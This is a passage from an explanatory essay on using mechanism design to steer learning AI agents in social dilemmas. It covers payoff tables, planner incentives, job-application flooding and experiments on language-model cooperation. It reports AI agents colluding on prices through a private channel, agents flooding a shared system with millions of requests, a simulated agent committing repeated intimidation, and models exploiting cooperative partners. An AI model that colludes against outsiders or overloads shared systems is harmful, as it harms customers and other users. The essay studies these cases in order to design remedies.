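# Mechanism design for artificial learning agents in social dilemmas

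## Social dilemmas, learning agents and outside planners

Mechanism design is the branch of economics that looks for rules or payments under which self-interested participants produce a desired outcome. Economists developed it for people and firms. Newer research applies it to computer programs that learn from reward, because such programs increasingly act for different people and firms and can learn behavior that leaves everyone worse off. Researchers study how an outside party, such as a platform or a regulator, could change the programs' incentives so that they learn to cooperate with each other and with people.

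Hiring is an everyday example of a social dilemma. Suppose Alice and Bob are both looking for work, and each pays for an AI agent that sends out applications. Such tools cost about $20, according to Royle (2026) in *CEO of the top-rated hiring platform says the job market is so bad...*, and some are advertised as applying to every job on Greenhouse, a large hiring platform. If only Alice's agent floods employers with applications, she reaches more of them than Bob. If everyone's agent does, recruiters can no longer tell serious applicants from automatic ones, and Alice and Bob are both worse off than if nobody had flooded employers.

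Greenhouse's chief executive, Daniel Chait, calls the result an "AI doom loop", in which employers use AI to filter the many applications they receive and rejected applicants respond by sending even more. The average job on Greenhouse now draws around 254 applicants. Axios (2026) reports that recruiters handle roughly 291 applications per hire, up from roughly 100 in early 2021. AI isn't the only cause, according to Chait, who also thinks too many people are chasing too few roles.

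Alice and Bob are in a social dilemma, where each participant has a reason to defect, although all do better if all cooperate. To cooperate is to choose the action that serves the group despite some personal loss or risk (here, applying only for jobs the user really wants). To defect is to serve or protect oneself in a way that harms the group. The real dilemma has a great many players, who together use up the recruiters' attention, but two are enough to show the structure.

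### Greed, fear and three games

| | Bob cooperates | Bob defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice cooperates** | R, R | S, T |
| **Alice defects** | T, S | P, P |

Alice's payoff comes first in each cell. R is the reward for mutual cooperation and P the punishment for mutual defection. T, the temptation, goes to a player who defects against a cooperator, and S, the "sucker's" payoff, goes to the cooperator. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, count such a table as a social dilemma when four conditions hold:

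1. R > P. Mutual cooperation beats mutual defection.
2. R > S. Mutual cooperation beats being the sucker.
3. 2R > T + S. Mutual cooperation also beats an even chance of exploiting or being exploited, so the players can't do as well by taking turns.
4. T > R, or P > S, or both. Somebody has a reason to defect.

The last condition contains two separate motives. Greed is T − R, the gain from defecting against a cooperator instead of cooperating too. Fear is P − S, the loss a player avoids by defecting against a defector. Both terms describe only payoffs, so they apply even to a program with no feelings. The third condition also limits greed. Rearranged, it requires greed minus fear to be smaller than R − P.

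Most of this research uses three games, which differ in which motives are present. The payoffs below are the standard examples in Leibo and colleagues' paper.

| Game | R | S | T | P | Greed | Fear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 3 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Chicken | 3 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Stag Hunt | 4 | 0 | 3 | 1 | −1 | 1 |

Hiring looks like a Prisoner's Dilemma. An applicant gains by flooding employers with applications if others hold back, and also if they don't, because a few careful applications would then be overlooked. Chicken is named after a game in which two drivers head straight at each other. Each wants the other to swerve, but would rather swerve alone than crash. In the Stag Hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only together, while either can catch a hare alone. Neither gains by abandoning a partner who keeps hunting the stag, but a hunter who waits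 for the stag catches nothing if the other has gone after hares.

A little algebra ties the three together. If Bob cooperates with probability *q*, then Alice's expected gain from defecting, compared with cooperating, is

$$q\,(T-R) + (1-q)\,(P-S)$$

Greed is therefore weighted by the probability that Bob cooperates, and fear by the probability that he defects. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, the gain from defecting is 1 whatever Bob does. In Chicken it is 2*q* − 1, so defecting is better when Bob cooperates more than half the time. In the Stag Hunt it is 1 − 2*q*, so defecting is better when he cooperates less than half the time.

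A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, in which no player can gain by changing only its own strategy. Counting only equilibria in which players don't randomise, the Prisoner's Dilemma has one, in which both players defect and get 1 each instead of the 3 each they would get by cooperating. Chicken has two, and in each of them one player defects while the other cooperates. The Stag Hunt also has two, mutual cooperation and mutual defection. This difference matters for a planner because only in the Stag Hunt can mutual cooperation sustain itself once established.

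### Players who are still learning

A learning agent is a program that changes its behaviour in response to the rewards or results it gets. The agents in Leibo and colleagues' experiments learn independently, so each treats the other as part of its surroundings, without reasoning about how the other learns. *Adaptive Mechanism Design* (Baumann, Graepel and Shawe-Taylor, 2018), the starting point for much of the later argument, uses even simpler agents. Each has a single adjustable number that sets its probability of cooperating. The agents learn by policy gradient, which means that at every step each agent shifts its number in the direction that raises its own expected reward.

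A learner like this moves towards defection when the expression above is positive and towards cooperation when it is negative. If two such agents play the Stag Hunt and each starts by cooperating a quarter of the time, the gain from defecting is 1 − 2 × ¼, or ½, so both shift towards defection. This lowers *q* for each of them, which increases the gain from defecting. They end up at mutual defection and receive 1 each, although mutual cooperation was also an equilibrium and would have given each of them 4.

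A planner is an outside party, human or program, that observes the agents and changes their rewards or rules to reach a social goal. In Baumann and colleagues' setup, the planner watches what the players do and then adds a reward or penalty, here called an incentive, to their payoffs from the game. Suppose the planner adds 2 to the payoff of anyone who cooperates in the Prisoner's Dilemma. R rises from 3 to 5 and S from 0 to 2, so greed and fear both fall from 1 to −1. Defecting now yields 1 less than cooperating whatever the other player does, so agents with the same learning rule as before learn to cooperate instead of defecting.

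The planner's goal is social welfare, a measure of how good an outcome is for the group. Baumann and colleagues use the sum of the players' own rewards. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this is 6 for mutual cooperation, 4 when one player exploits the other, and 2 for mutual defection. The sum excludes the planner's payments. Otherwise, the planner could raise the total just by handing out money.

### What changes from classical mechanism design

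Game theory usually starts from a game and works out how people will play it. In mechanism design, as *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) puts it, the behaviour is given and the game is the unknown. The classic example is the second-price auction, which the economist William Vickrey analysed in 1961. Each buyer submits one sealed bid, and the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. Suppose a painting is worth $100 to Alice. Her bid affects whether she wins but not what she pays if she does. If the best rival bid is $80, an honest bid of $100 gets her the painting for $80, a gain of $20 that she would miss by bidding $70. If the best rival bid is $120, she can win only by bidding more than the painting is worth to her, and she then overpays by $20. Bidding honestly is best for her in both cases, and the painting goes to whoever values it most. Tacchetti, Koster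 and colleagues (2025), in *Deep mechanism design*, point out that more obvious rules don't lead buyers to report their values honestly. Buyers who must pay their own bids understate what the item is worth to them, and buyers who face a preset price overstate it.

All this relies on Alice working out her best strategy, or at least acting as if she had. Classical designers generally assume that players do this and so reach an equilibrium. Tacchetti and colleagues call these assumptions strong and note that real people are often noisy or short-sighted.

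Learning agents may need a planner's help even when equilibrium analysis reveals no problem. Mutual cooperation is already an equilibrium in the Stag Hunt, but two agents that start by cooperating a quarter of the time will never reach it unaided. The planner therefore has to consider where the learners start, how fast they change, and how they will respond to the next reward. Baumann and colleagues' planner, for example, chooses its payments by predicting each learner's next update. Announcing a rule isn't enough, because an agent that learns only from reward doesn't react to an incentive until it has received it. However, the planner may be able to push learners past a threshold and then stop paying.

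Agents built on large language models fit this picture less clearly because they can read a rule and respond to it at once. *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines* (2026) treats one such model as the participant in a mechanism. The model follows its instructions, but how well it plays depends on the information it gets, so the designer mainly has to choose what to reveal.

### Payoffs, rules and the agents themselves

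An outside party that dislikes what agents have learned can change the rewards for their actions, as in the example of the planner that rewards cooperators. It can also change the rules by changing which actions are available, in what order, and who sees what. Contracts that agents can sign with each other and mediators that act for those who opt in are changes of this kind. Alternatively, someone can change the agents themselves by training them differently from the start. *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (Baumann, 2022) describes changing the agents as the wider aim of the field, and proposes agents that estimate how cooperative their partner is and cooperate to about the same degree.

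Greenhouse has tried two remedies for its flood of applications. Job seekers can now flag one role a month, across the whole platform, as their top choice. This creates a scarce signal that no agent can mass-produce from a single account. Chait says that candidates who use it get hired at about five times the rate of everyone else. This doesn't establish whether the rule works, because people who choose one job carefully may well be stronger candidates for it anyway. The company has also bought an AI interviewing firm so that every applicant can have an interview. Chait argues that nobody will send a thousand applications if each one requires an interview. An agent that could do the interview for its user would remove this deterrent.

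Greenhouse can't rewrite Alice's agent. The vendor could, but its customers are paying for volume. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, describes the same difficulty wherever agents from different organisations interact, because the interaction can cause failures that no single organisation's controls can address. If one developer trained every agent, it could give them a common goal and the dilemma would disappear. Outside planners are of interest because usually no such developer exists.

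### The case in six premises

Baumann and colleagues give reasons to study this now, but they don't set them out as an argument. The six premises below are a reconstruction from their paper and later work. They support the fairly modest conclusion that it is worth learning how to steer such agents by incentives and preparing deployed systems for it. For that, the premises only need to be plausible enough to act on.

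1. *Learning agents will be common, and will face social dilemmas with each other and with people.* In 2018 this was a forecast. For Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), the AI company let agents built on its Claude models trade for 69 of its employees, and they struck 186 deals over real belongings with no human signing off. Haggling over a used bike is bargaining and not obviously a social dilemma, so the experiment supports only the part about agents acting for different users.

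2. *Left alone, many of these agents will defect.* Baumann and colleagues' learners failed to reach mutual cooperation in all three games. If newer agents cooperate without help, a planner has little to do.

3. *An outside party can make cooperation the thing they learn, at bearable cost.* Without the words about cost this would be trivial. A planner with unlimited funds can pay every player whatever the other players earn, and then all of them want the same thing.

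4. *This carries over from toy learners to modern agents and to people.* The 2018 agents had one adjustable number each. *GT-HarmBench* (2026) offers some early support: its experimenters added descriptions of five classical mechanisms to 1,535 two-player scenarios and gave them to six AI models. The fraction of play that was best for the group rose by between 0.04 and 0.31, depending on the model. But those models read about an incentive. They did not learn from receiving one.

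5. *The goal and the power of the outside party can be made legitimate.* Baumann and colleagues call the sum of rewards a natural metric. It is also blind to distribution, since a split of 4 and 0 scores the same as 2 and 2. And it leaves out anyone who isn't a player. Pricing agents that learn to keep prices high together are cooperating by this measure, at the expense of every customer; the usual word for that is collusion. A planner that works well is more dangerous in the wrong hands than one that doesn't work.

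6. *Deployed systems can be built to allow it.* An incentive has to reach whatever part of the agent does the learning, and the planner has to see enough of the agent's behaviour to know what to reward. Baumann and colleagues end their paper by recommending agents with transparent intentions and simple, cheap ways to pay or penalise them. Nothing in a $20 application tool obliges its vendor to supply either.

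## Where AI agents face social dilemmas, and how an incentive can reach them

The first premise is that learning agents will be common and face social dilemmas. Job-application agents are already common on Greenhouse, and their users already face a social dilemma. It is less clear whether these agents learn. A vendor could create the same flood of applications with a fixed program that applies for every job.

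### Deployments, pilots and forecasts

German petrol stations are an older case, and their pricing algorithms do adapt. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) reports that stations widely adopted these algorithms from 2017. The algorithms adjust fuel prices using past prices, the weather and information about competitors. In markets with two sellers, adoption raised margins over the wholesale price by 28%.

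Language-model agents that interact with each other are newer. Hammond and colleagues wrote in February 2025 that groups of advanced agents were still fairly rare, and that existing groups often worked in tightly controlled places such as automated warehouses. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Report*, which announced their study, added that most of the dynamics they warn about had not yet emerged.

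Anthropic has since run two markets with real goods. In Project Deal, agents haggled over employees' belongings. In *Project Swap* (2026), employees in six offices each brought a book to give away, chatted with Claude for about five minutes about their reading, and sent an agent to trade for them. The agents' book rankings agreed with their users' own rankings on 61% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. The market fell short mainly because the agents lacked information about their users, and paying agents to cooperate wouldn't supply it. Both markets were pilots inside Anthropic, and its own models powered every agent.

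The closest thing to a social dilemma among such agents comes from a laboratory experiment in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), in which experimenters asked agents to get jobs through a system with limited capacity. Agents that had no other way to coordinate wrote programs that contacted the system 30 times a second. In one run they sent 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs. Anthropic attributes the flood of requests to the tendency of copies of one model to make the same choice when in the same position. The agents also had one operator, so the experiment shows how such agents can behave, but not how often agents with different owners end up in this situation together.

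Much of the remaining literature consists of forecasts or simulations. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025), in *The Coasean Singularity?*, analyse a future in which agents search, negotiate and pay on people's behalf. Bariach and Law (2026), in *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms*, compare agents to fishing boats called on to turn back because of whales. Ninety boats obey and return empty, while ten go on and return with a catch, so the obedient captains have less reason to obey next time. Bariach and Law expect agents to face this problem "soon". *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026) finds that most economic simulations are small and heavily restricted, often with just two agents in a market.

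There is good evidence that agents act for different owners, and in at least one large deployment those owners face a social dilemma. There is much less evidence that deployed language-model agents learn from interacting with each other.

### An economy that nobody planned

*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) classifies markets of AI agents by two properties. A market can be intentional, meaning somebody designed it, or emergent, meaning it grew out of many separate decisions to use agents. It can also be permeable, meaning events inside it affect the human economy and vice versa, or impermeable, meaning it is sealed off from the human economy.

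The hiring flood is emergent because nobody designed a market where application agents face employers' filters, and it is permeable because it affects who gets work. Project Deal was intentional, but still permeable enough that one employee ended up with a snowboard identical to one he already owned.

Tomašev and colleagues think the world is heading for a vast agent economy that is both accidental and permeable. They worry that a failure like the "flash crash" of 2010, in which automated trading is thought to have set off a sudden collapse in share prices, could start among agents and spread to everyone else. Their paper takes this trend as its starting assumption and doesn't try to measure it.

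Their point about permeability is more useful here. A sealed market would be worthless, because agents have to deliver something to people outside it. The choice is how far to open it, and no single actor makes that choice for everyone. Suppose that hotel sites would all be safer if they limited what agents could do, but any site that did so alone would lose bookings to the others. The sites would then face a social dilemma, so a platform that could act as planner for its users' agents may need a planner too.

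Tomašev and colleagues' example of what a designed market could do also involves hotels. Two assistants want the same room on the same date, and one gives it up for a payment. Suppose the room is worth $50 more to Alice than her second choice, and $20 more to Bob than his. If Bob's agent gives up the room for $35, each user is $15 better off than if Bob had simply taken it. Tomašev and colleagues imagine the payment in a currency for agents, which Bob's agent could spend on another request that matters more to him. The basic gain comes from Alice and Bob valuing the room differently, so it doesn't require such a currency.

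### Which failures are social dilemmas

The hotel example is ordinary bargaining, but a small change makes it a dilemma. Hammond and colleagues imagine an assistant that reserves a table at every restaurant in town within minutes, so its user can choose later and cancel the rest. This is convenient for one user, but if everyone does it, the restaurants look full and nobody can book.

Hammond and colleagues distinguish three ways for a group of agents to fail. Miscoordination is a failure to cooperate among agents with the same goal. They demonstrated it with two driving models, one trained on the American convention of moving right for an emergency vehicle and the other on the Indian convention of moving left. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, while models without this training failed in 2. This isn't a social dilemma, since neither model had anything to gain from blocking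 the vehicle. They needed a shared convention, which a fine for selfishness would not have given them.

Conflict is a failure to cooperate among agents whose goals differ but partly overlap. It covers any outcome that could be improved for someone without making anyone else worse off. Social dilemmas are examples, as are wars, threats and extortion. The Stag Hunt is a borderline case. It resembles miscoordination because both hunters would prefer to catch the stag. But when one leaves for a hare, only the other goes hungry, so it counts as conflict under the strict definition.

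Collusion is cooperation that outsiders have reason to oppose. The colluding players have usually solved a social dilemma. For example, each of two petrol stations gains by undercutting the other, but both earn more if neither does than if both do. When Anthropic's experimenters put three to eight profit-seeking agents into a pricing game with a private channel, the agents had agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without a direct channel, they still matched each other's prices to the penny through a public listings board.

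### A town where the money stopped moving

It can be hard to tell which kind of failure produced a bad outcome. Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun (2026), in *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?*, placed 100 language-model agents in a simulation of Lakeside, a district of Pokhara in Nepal. The agents worked shifts and bought food, and some owned businesses whose prices and wages they could set. Tourist arrivals rose from one every two hours in the quietest condition to six an hour in the busiest, and business revenue rose 4.62-fold. Total wages rose by 3%, which is within the noise, and owners changed about 0.3% of the 3,981 prices on their menus.

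Agents also spent little of the money given directly to them. Twenty randomly chosen agents each received 5,000 rupees, and thirteen simulated days later they still held 96.7% of the money. Human households typically spend between a fifth and a half of a windfall.

It's unclear whether saving is a social dilemma here. An agent that saves keeps its own money safe but provides less income for others, so if everyone saves, everyone's income suffers. This is a social dilemma only if the agents would be better off if they all spent, which Regmi and colleagues didn't measure. That is doubtful because they also found that wages didn't follow revenue, so extra spending would probably have ended up with the business owners.

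The unchanged prices fit a social dilemma even less well. A selfish owner whose revenue had just multiplied would at least try charging more, but agents set a price only about 18 times per run, out of roughly 28,000 actions. The designers were partly responsible, because they made the initial menus sticky. They also capped the number of conversations, which was the main reason that 97% of invitations to talk failed, though the agents kept sending them.

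Inattention looks like the best explanation, although the experiment can't settle it. Regmi and colleagues suggest reminding owners that they can raise wages when a shift sells out, but they didn't test this. If wages follow revenue after the reminder, the owners needed a reminder. If owners understand the option but each waits for the others to pay more first, they may need an incentive.

### An agent with nothing to lose

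A planner who has found a real dilemma may want to fine agents that defect. One objection is that a fine has no effect on a program. Pearson, in *Capitalizing Untethered AI Agents*, notes that AI agents cannot legally hold assets, so there is nothing to take from them. Anthropic's experimenters write that agents enter a market with "no reputation to lose". Kolt (2026), in a law review article, warns more generally that incentives, monitoring and enforcement may not work on agents that make decisions nobody can interpret and act at enormous speed and scale.

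But the learners in Baumann and colleagues' experiments had nothing to lose either, and payments still changed their behavior. An incentive works if it reaches something that adjusts in response. With deployed agents, this can happen in four places, and only one requires anyone to own anything.

| Route | What "learning" means | How fast it acts | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Rewards change the model's internal numbers | Over many updates, and after release only if training continues | The developer |
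| Description | The agent reads about the payoffs and chooses differently, while the model stays the same | At the next decision | Whoever writes the agent's instructions |
| Selection | Users drop agents that earn less, so the mix of agents changes | As fast as users compare and switch | Users, and the vendors competing for them |
| Billing | The user pays, then changes the agent's settings or instructions | As fast as bills arrive and someone acts on them | The user |

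A planner may set the size of the fine, but somebody else controls each of these routes.

### One fine, followed through each route

Suppose Alice and Bob run repair shops, and their purchasing agents look up spare parts on the same online service. An agent that checks prices constantly finds its user $20 a day in extra bargains, but it slows the service, which costs the other user $30. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, because constant checking earns an agent's user $20 more whatever the other agent does, yet if both agents do it, each user loses $10. The service's operator then fines constant checking $30 a day, equal to the harm it does.

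**Training.** The fine can act here if the developer includes it in the reward, for example by training the agent on a copy of the service and rewarding it with its user's gains minus any fines. Take an agent like Baumann and colleagues', with one number θ that sets its probability *p* of checking constantly. If θ sets *p* through the standard S-shaped logistic curve, policy gradient moves θ in proportion to

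$$p\,(1-p)\,(20-30)$$

The result is negative, so the agent learns to check less. It is −2.5 at *p* = ½ but only about −0.1 at *p* = 0.99. An agent that almost always chooses to check constantly therefore unlearns the habit about 25 times more slowly at first, because it seldom tries the alternative.

The fine also has to be likely enough to deter the agent. *Alignment as equilibrium design* approaches AI alignment through incentives and correction, starting from the economist Gary Becker's "rational offender", who weighs the gain from an offence against the expected penalty. If the operator catches constant checking only a third of the time, the expected fine is $10 and the agent learns to keep checking constantly. The fine would have to exceed $60 to deter it. If the developer stops training the model when it releases the agent, the model learns nothing from fines that Alice pays afterwards.

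The operator could instead publish the fine in terms that the agent reads before using the service. If Alice has told her agent to maximise her profit, it can subtract the $30 fine from the $20 gain and immediately check less often. This needs no new training, but it works only while the agent can see the terms. It also depends on Alice's instructions. An agent told to find the cheapest parts, with no mention of fees, may ignore the fine and still be doing what she asked.

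Some evidence suggests that instructions matter less than users expect. In Project Deal, Anthropic found that telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect on how often it sold or, after adjusting for higher asking prices, on the prices it got. Project Swap reran its markets dozens of times and found that the choice of model affected negotiating outcomes more than the instructions did. In both projects, however, the instructions were about how to trade. A fine changes what the trade is worth, which may be easier for an agent to act on.

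**Selection.** Suppose that no agent ever changes, but some vendors sell restrained agents and others sell agents that check constantly. If a fine is always enforced, a restrained agent leaves its user $10 a day better off. People want an agent for what it gets them, which Shahidi and colleagues call derived demand, so users should move to restrained agents over time.

People first have to notice the difference, and in Project Deal they didn't. Anthropic secretly gave some participants a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, instead of Claude Opus 4.5. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, in a market where the median price was $12. Yet participants rated the two models' deals almost equally fair, at 4.05 and 4.06 on a seven-point scale where 4 meant fair to both sides. Twenty-eight people had Opus in one of the two mixed markets and Haiku in the other,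 and 11 of them preferred their results with Haiku. A fine listed on a bill is easier to spot than a bargain the agent missed, so selection may work better for fines than this result suggests. Selection would also favour any agent that finds a way to check constantly without getting caught.

Alice's first monthly bill shows $900 in fines, against $600 in extra bargains, so she limits how often her agent may check. Alice, who has money to lose, is the learner here, and her agent only has to obey the new limit. Madmon and Tennenholtz (2025), in *Position*, treat the design of agents as a game between the people the agents serve, and show that its equilibria can be collectively harmful. In their terms, the fine changes which agent Alice wants to use.

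This is the strongest answer to Pearson's objection, but it requires a user whom the operator can identify and charge. An "untethered" agent has no such user, so the operator would have no one to bill. Kolt's worry about speed also applies. A program that contacts the service 30 times a second sends about 2.6 million requests a day, so it may do most of the damage before Alice opens a monthly bill. Charging her as the requests arrive, with an automatic spending limit, would shorten the delay.

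### What happened when experimenters penalised agents

*Guardrails Between Agents* (Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin, 2026) tested penalties on ten agents, all running on the same Grok model, in a simulated town. The agents could work, talk and vote, but they could also steal, burn down buildings, and punch or intimidate each other. Intimidation was the most common crime. It earned the culprit 80 points of "Influence", which raised an agent's pay for work, but the culprit lost 210 points if a report was proven.

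The experimenters compared two ways of proving a report. One used witnesses, with success rates taken from Australian crime statistics. The other used a signed record of every action, which proved every true report. Over five pairs of runs, agents committed 154 crimes with witnesses and 118 with the signed record.

One agent, Anchor, committed 233 of those 272 crimes and received 54 of the 57 penalties. An agent that reoffended after a penalty typically did so one simulated hour later. The other nine agents together committed 28 crimes under witness proof and 11 under the signed record. This drop may have come from the proof itself or from the agents' instructions, which told them how certain proof was.

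The penalty was too small to test whether penalties work on an agent like Anchor. Victims and witnesses reported about a third of crimes, so even with certain proof, the expected penalty for intimidation was about 69 points, less than the 80 it earned. An agent that cared only about Influence would have carried on too. On these numbers, crime loses more points than it earns on average once agents report more than 38% of it.

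A larger penalty might still have failed. Anchor's profile told it to "manufacture productive conflict", and in its written reasoning it treated being reported as more conflict. Nobody had told it that Influence was what mattered. This is the weakness of the description route, because a penalty works only if it takes away something the agent has been instructed to pursue. Hyland-Wood and colleagues have an interest in the outcome because they designed the record system and the rules that can block crimes in advance, but they registered their hypotheses beforehand and published their data.

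Other experiments they review have mixed results. In *Law in Silico*, agents making single decisions committed fewer simulated crimes when they believed punishment would be harsher. In public goods games, where players choose how much to contribute to a common pot, models built to reason at length often avoided joining an institution that punished free-riders, while some simpler models joined it and cooperated. An agent's response to a penalty can therefore depend on the model as well as the size of the fine.

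## Whether AI agents cooperate without outside help

Baumann and colleagues' learners failed to reach mutual cooperation without a planner, but those learners were very simple and had no memory of earlier rounds. Language models might cooperate where they didn't, because language models can keep track of what a partner has done and have learned from a vast amount of human writing about fairness and trust.

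### The drift towards defection

Suppose Alice's and Bob's agents play the Prisoner's Dilemma with R = 3, S = 0, T = 4 and P = 1. Alice's agent cooperates with probability *p* and Bob's with probability *q*. Alice's expected reward is

$$p\,[3q + 0(1-q)] + (1-p)\,[4q + 1(1-q)] = 1 + 3q - p$$

As *p* rises, this changes at a rate of −1, so every policy gradient step lowers *p*. (A real learner estimates this rate from the rounds it has played, so an unlucky sample can push *p* up for a while.)

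Alice gains 3 when Bob's agent cooperates and loses 1 when her own does. Her agent can adjust only *p*, its own probability of cooperating, so it learns to cooperate less. Bob's agent is in the same position. If both agents start by cooperating 90% of the time, Alice and Bob each get 2.8 on average, but the agents then drift towards never cooperating, where each person gets 1.

In the Stag Hunt, whether this rate is positive or negative depends on how often the partner cooperates, so two learners that both start out cooperating more than half the time need no outside help.

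Language models can also learn to play greedily when each is trained only on its own reward. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) trained several open models this way, using standard reinforcement learning, on a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with neutral labels for the two actions and on two games about dividing items. The models tended to cooperate at first, but in all three games their average rewards ended at the level of greedy play. The trained agents could also exploit GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model that hadn't had this training and cooperated too readily.

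### What repetition can change

Cooperation can pay when the same players meet again. Suppose Bob's agent cooperates until Alice's defects, and then defects forever. If Alice's agent defects, it gets 4 once and 1 in every later round, instead of 3 every time. With a probability δ of another round after each one, cooperating is at least as good when

$$\frac{3}{1-\delta} \ge 4 + \frac{\delta}{1-\delta}$$

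which means δ ≥ ⅓. So mutual cooperation can be an equilibrium even in fairly short relationships.

Some simple learners can learn to cooperate without a planner. *Self-Play Q-learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2023) proves that Q-learning, which estimates how much each action is worth in each situation, can converge to a cooperative strategy called Pavlov when a learner plays against itself. Pavlov repeats its last action after a good result and switches after a bad one. With the payoffs above, a player that defects against a Pavlov partner gains 1 in that round. Both players defect in the next round, which gives the first defector 2 less than mutual cooperation would have, and then both return to cooperating. Defecting therefore lowers a player's expected total payoff if another round is more likely than not.

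These learners can also settle on always defecting, so the proof shows that cooperation is possible, not that it is the usual result. The starting point matters here too. If Bob's agent doesn't yet respond to what Alice's agent did in the previous round, her agent gains nothing in later rounds by cooperating now, and the rate of change is −1 again.

### Reasoning models and free-riding

Early language models often cooperated more than the payoffs alone would justify. *Nicer than Humans* (Fontana, Pierri and Aiello, 2025) found that Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 cooperated more than people typically do in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, and were especially forgiving when the opponent defected less than 30% of the time. Llama 3 was closer to people, and exploited any opponent that didn't always cooperate.

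In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) compared ordinary language models with four counterparts that reason at length before answering. Each model played a single-round Prisoner's Dilemma 100 times.

| Developer | Ordinary model: times it cooperated | Reasoning model: times it cooperated |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o: 95 | o1: 16 |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash: 96 | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking: 3 |
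| DeepSeek | V3: 3 | R1: 0 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet: 100 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking: 96 |

In one experiment, GPT-4o played a four-player public goods game, in which contributions are doubled and split equally among the players. Each point a player contributes therefore returns only half a point to that player. GPT-4o contributed 96% of the time when it answered directly and 33% of the time after fifteen steps of reasoning.

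These are single-round games, in which a player maximizing its points should defect, and the reasoning models may have worked that out. Li and Shirado's ten-round version is more worrying, because all-GPT-4o groups averaged 3,932 points while all-o1 groups averaged 740. In groups with two of each, o1 began to contribute more and GPT-4o less, and overall cooperation fell from 57.5% to below half.

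In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025), seven copies of one model played a similar game for 15 rounds and could choose to join a group whose members could reward or punish each other. Llama 3.3 70B contributed 18.7 of its 20 tokens on average, close to the 18.3 that people gave in an earlier experiment. GPT-4o contributed 13.7 and o1-mini 5.4. More reasoning didn't always reduce contributions, since OpenAI's o3-mini contributed 9.3 tokens at its low reasoning setting and 12.6 at its high one. At the high setting it earned about 37 tokens a round, less than the 40 each agent would have had if nobody had contributed. Punishment is the likely cause, since each token spent on it took three from the target.

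### Cooperative until told to maximise

Better reasoning doesn't consistently make more recent models defect. In *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Llama 3.3 70B. They asked each model 50 times what it would do in the first round, and 50 times after each possible result of the previous round. This gave them the model's whole strategy, so they could calculate how it would fare against any opponent.

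Every model cooperated after mutual cooperation, and only Gemini sometimes defected in the first round. All five strategies were Nash equilibria if the game never ended, but only GPT-4o's and Llama's were if it had a 1% chance of ending after each round. Claude defected once after an opponent exploited it, and cooperated again after mutual defection. Pal and colleagues set the payoff for defecting against a cooperator at 5, so an opponent could gain 2 points by defecting against Claude and lose 2 in the next round if there was one. With a 1% chance of ending, the opponent's average net gain was 0.02 points, so a strategy can fail to be an equilibrium by very little.

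The models' instructions mattered far more. When Pal and colleagues added the sentence "Maximize your own number of points", Claude, GPT-4o and Gemini switched to defecting almost always. Alice might give the same instruction to an agent that works for her, but two agents that follow such a strategy get 1 point each per round instead of 3.

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models and found cooperation rates from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. The company that made a model was the best predictor of its rate. Between model generations, Google's rate rose from 8.3% with Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8% with Gemini 3 Flash, while the rate for OpenAI's small models fell after GPT-4o Mini, which cooperated 50.3% of the time.

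A flaw in the comparison is that the frontier models played only against fixed strategies, once in each condition, while the cheaper models also played each other. Different opponents can't explain GPT-5 Nano's low cooperation rate, however, because it cooperated only 2.1% of the time even after its opponent had cooperated. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 92.8% of the time after its opponent cooperated and 4.5% of the time after its opponent defected. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in more than half of its games up to the ninth of ten rounds, but in none of them in the last round.

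Llama 3.3 70B's results are a reason not to treat any of these figures as a fixed trait of a model. It was the most generous model in Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues' public goods game and always returned cooperation in Pal and colleagues' test. Yet Affonso found that it cooperated only 14.3% of the time after an opponent cooperated, and more often after an opponent defected. The studies used different games and wording, which was apparently enough to change the model's behavior.

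Some models cooperate even where people mostly don't. Gao and Raffo (2026), in *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models*, reproduced an experiment in which partners change between rounds, so a player can't expect a partner to return a favour. People cooperated 28.5% of the time on average, while several open models cooperated more than 80% of the time.

### The newest models get worse with practice

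*OpenSocialJax* (Guo, Fang et al., 2026) tested models from the second half of 2026, including Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Qwen3.8-27B. Five agents shared a small simulated world for five trials. They couldn't talk to each other, and each saw only its own score. The models' weights stayed fixed, but each agent kept notes between trials, so it could still learn from its results.

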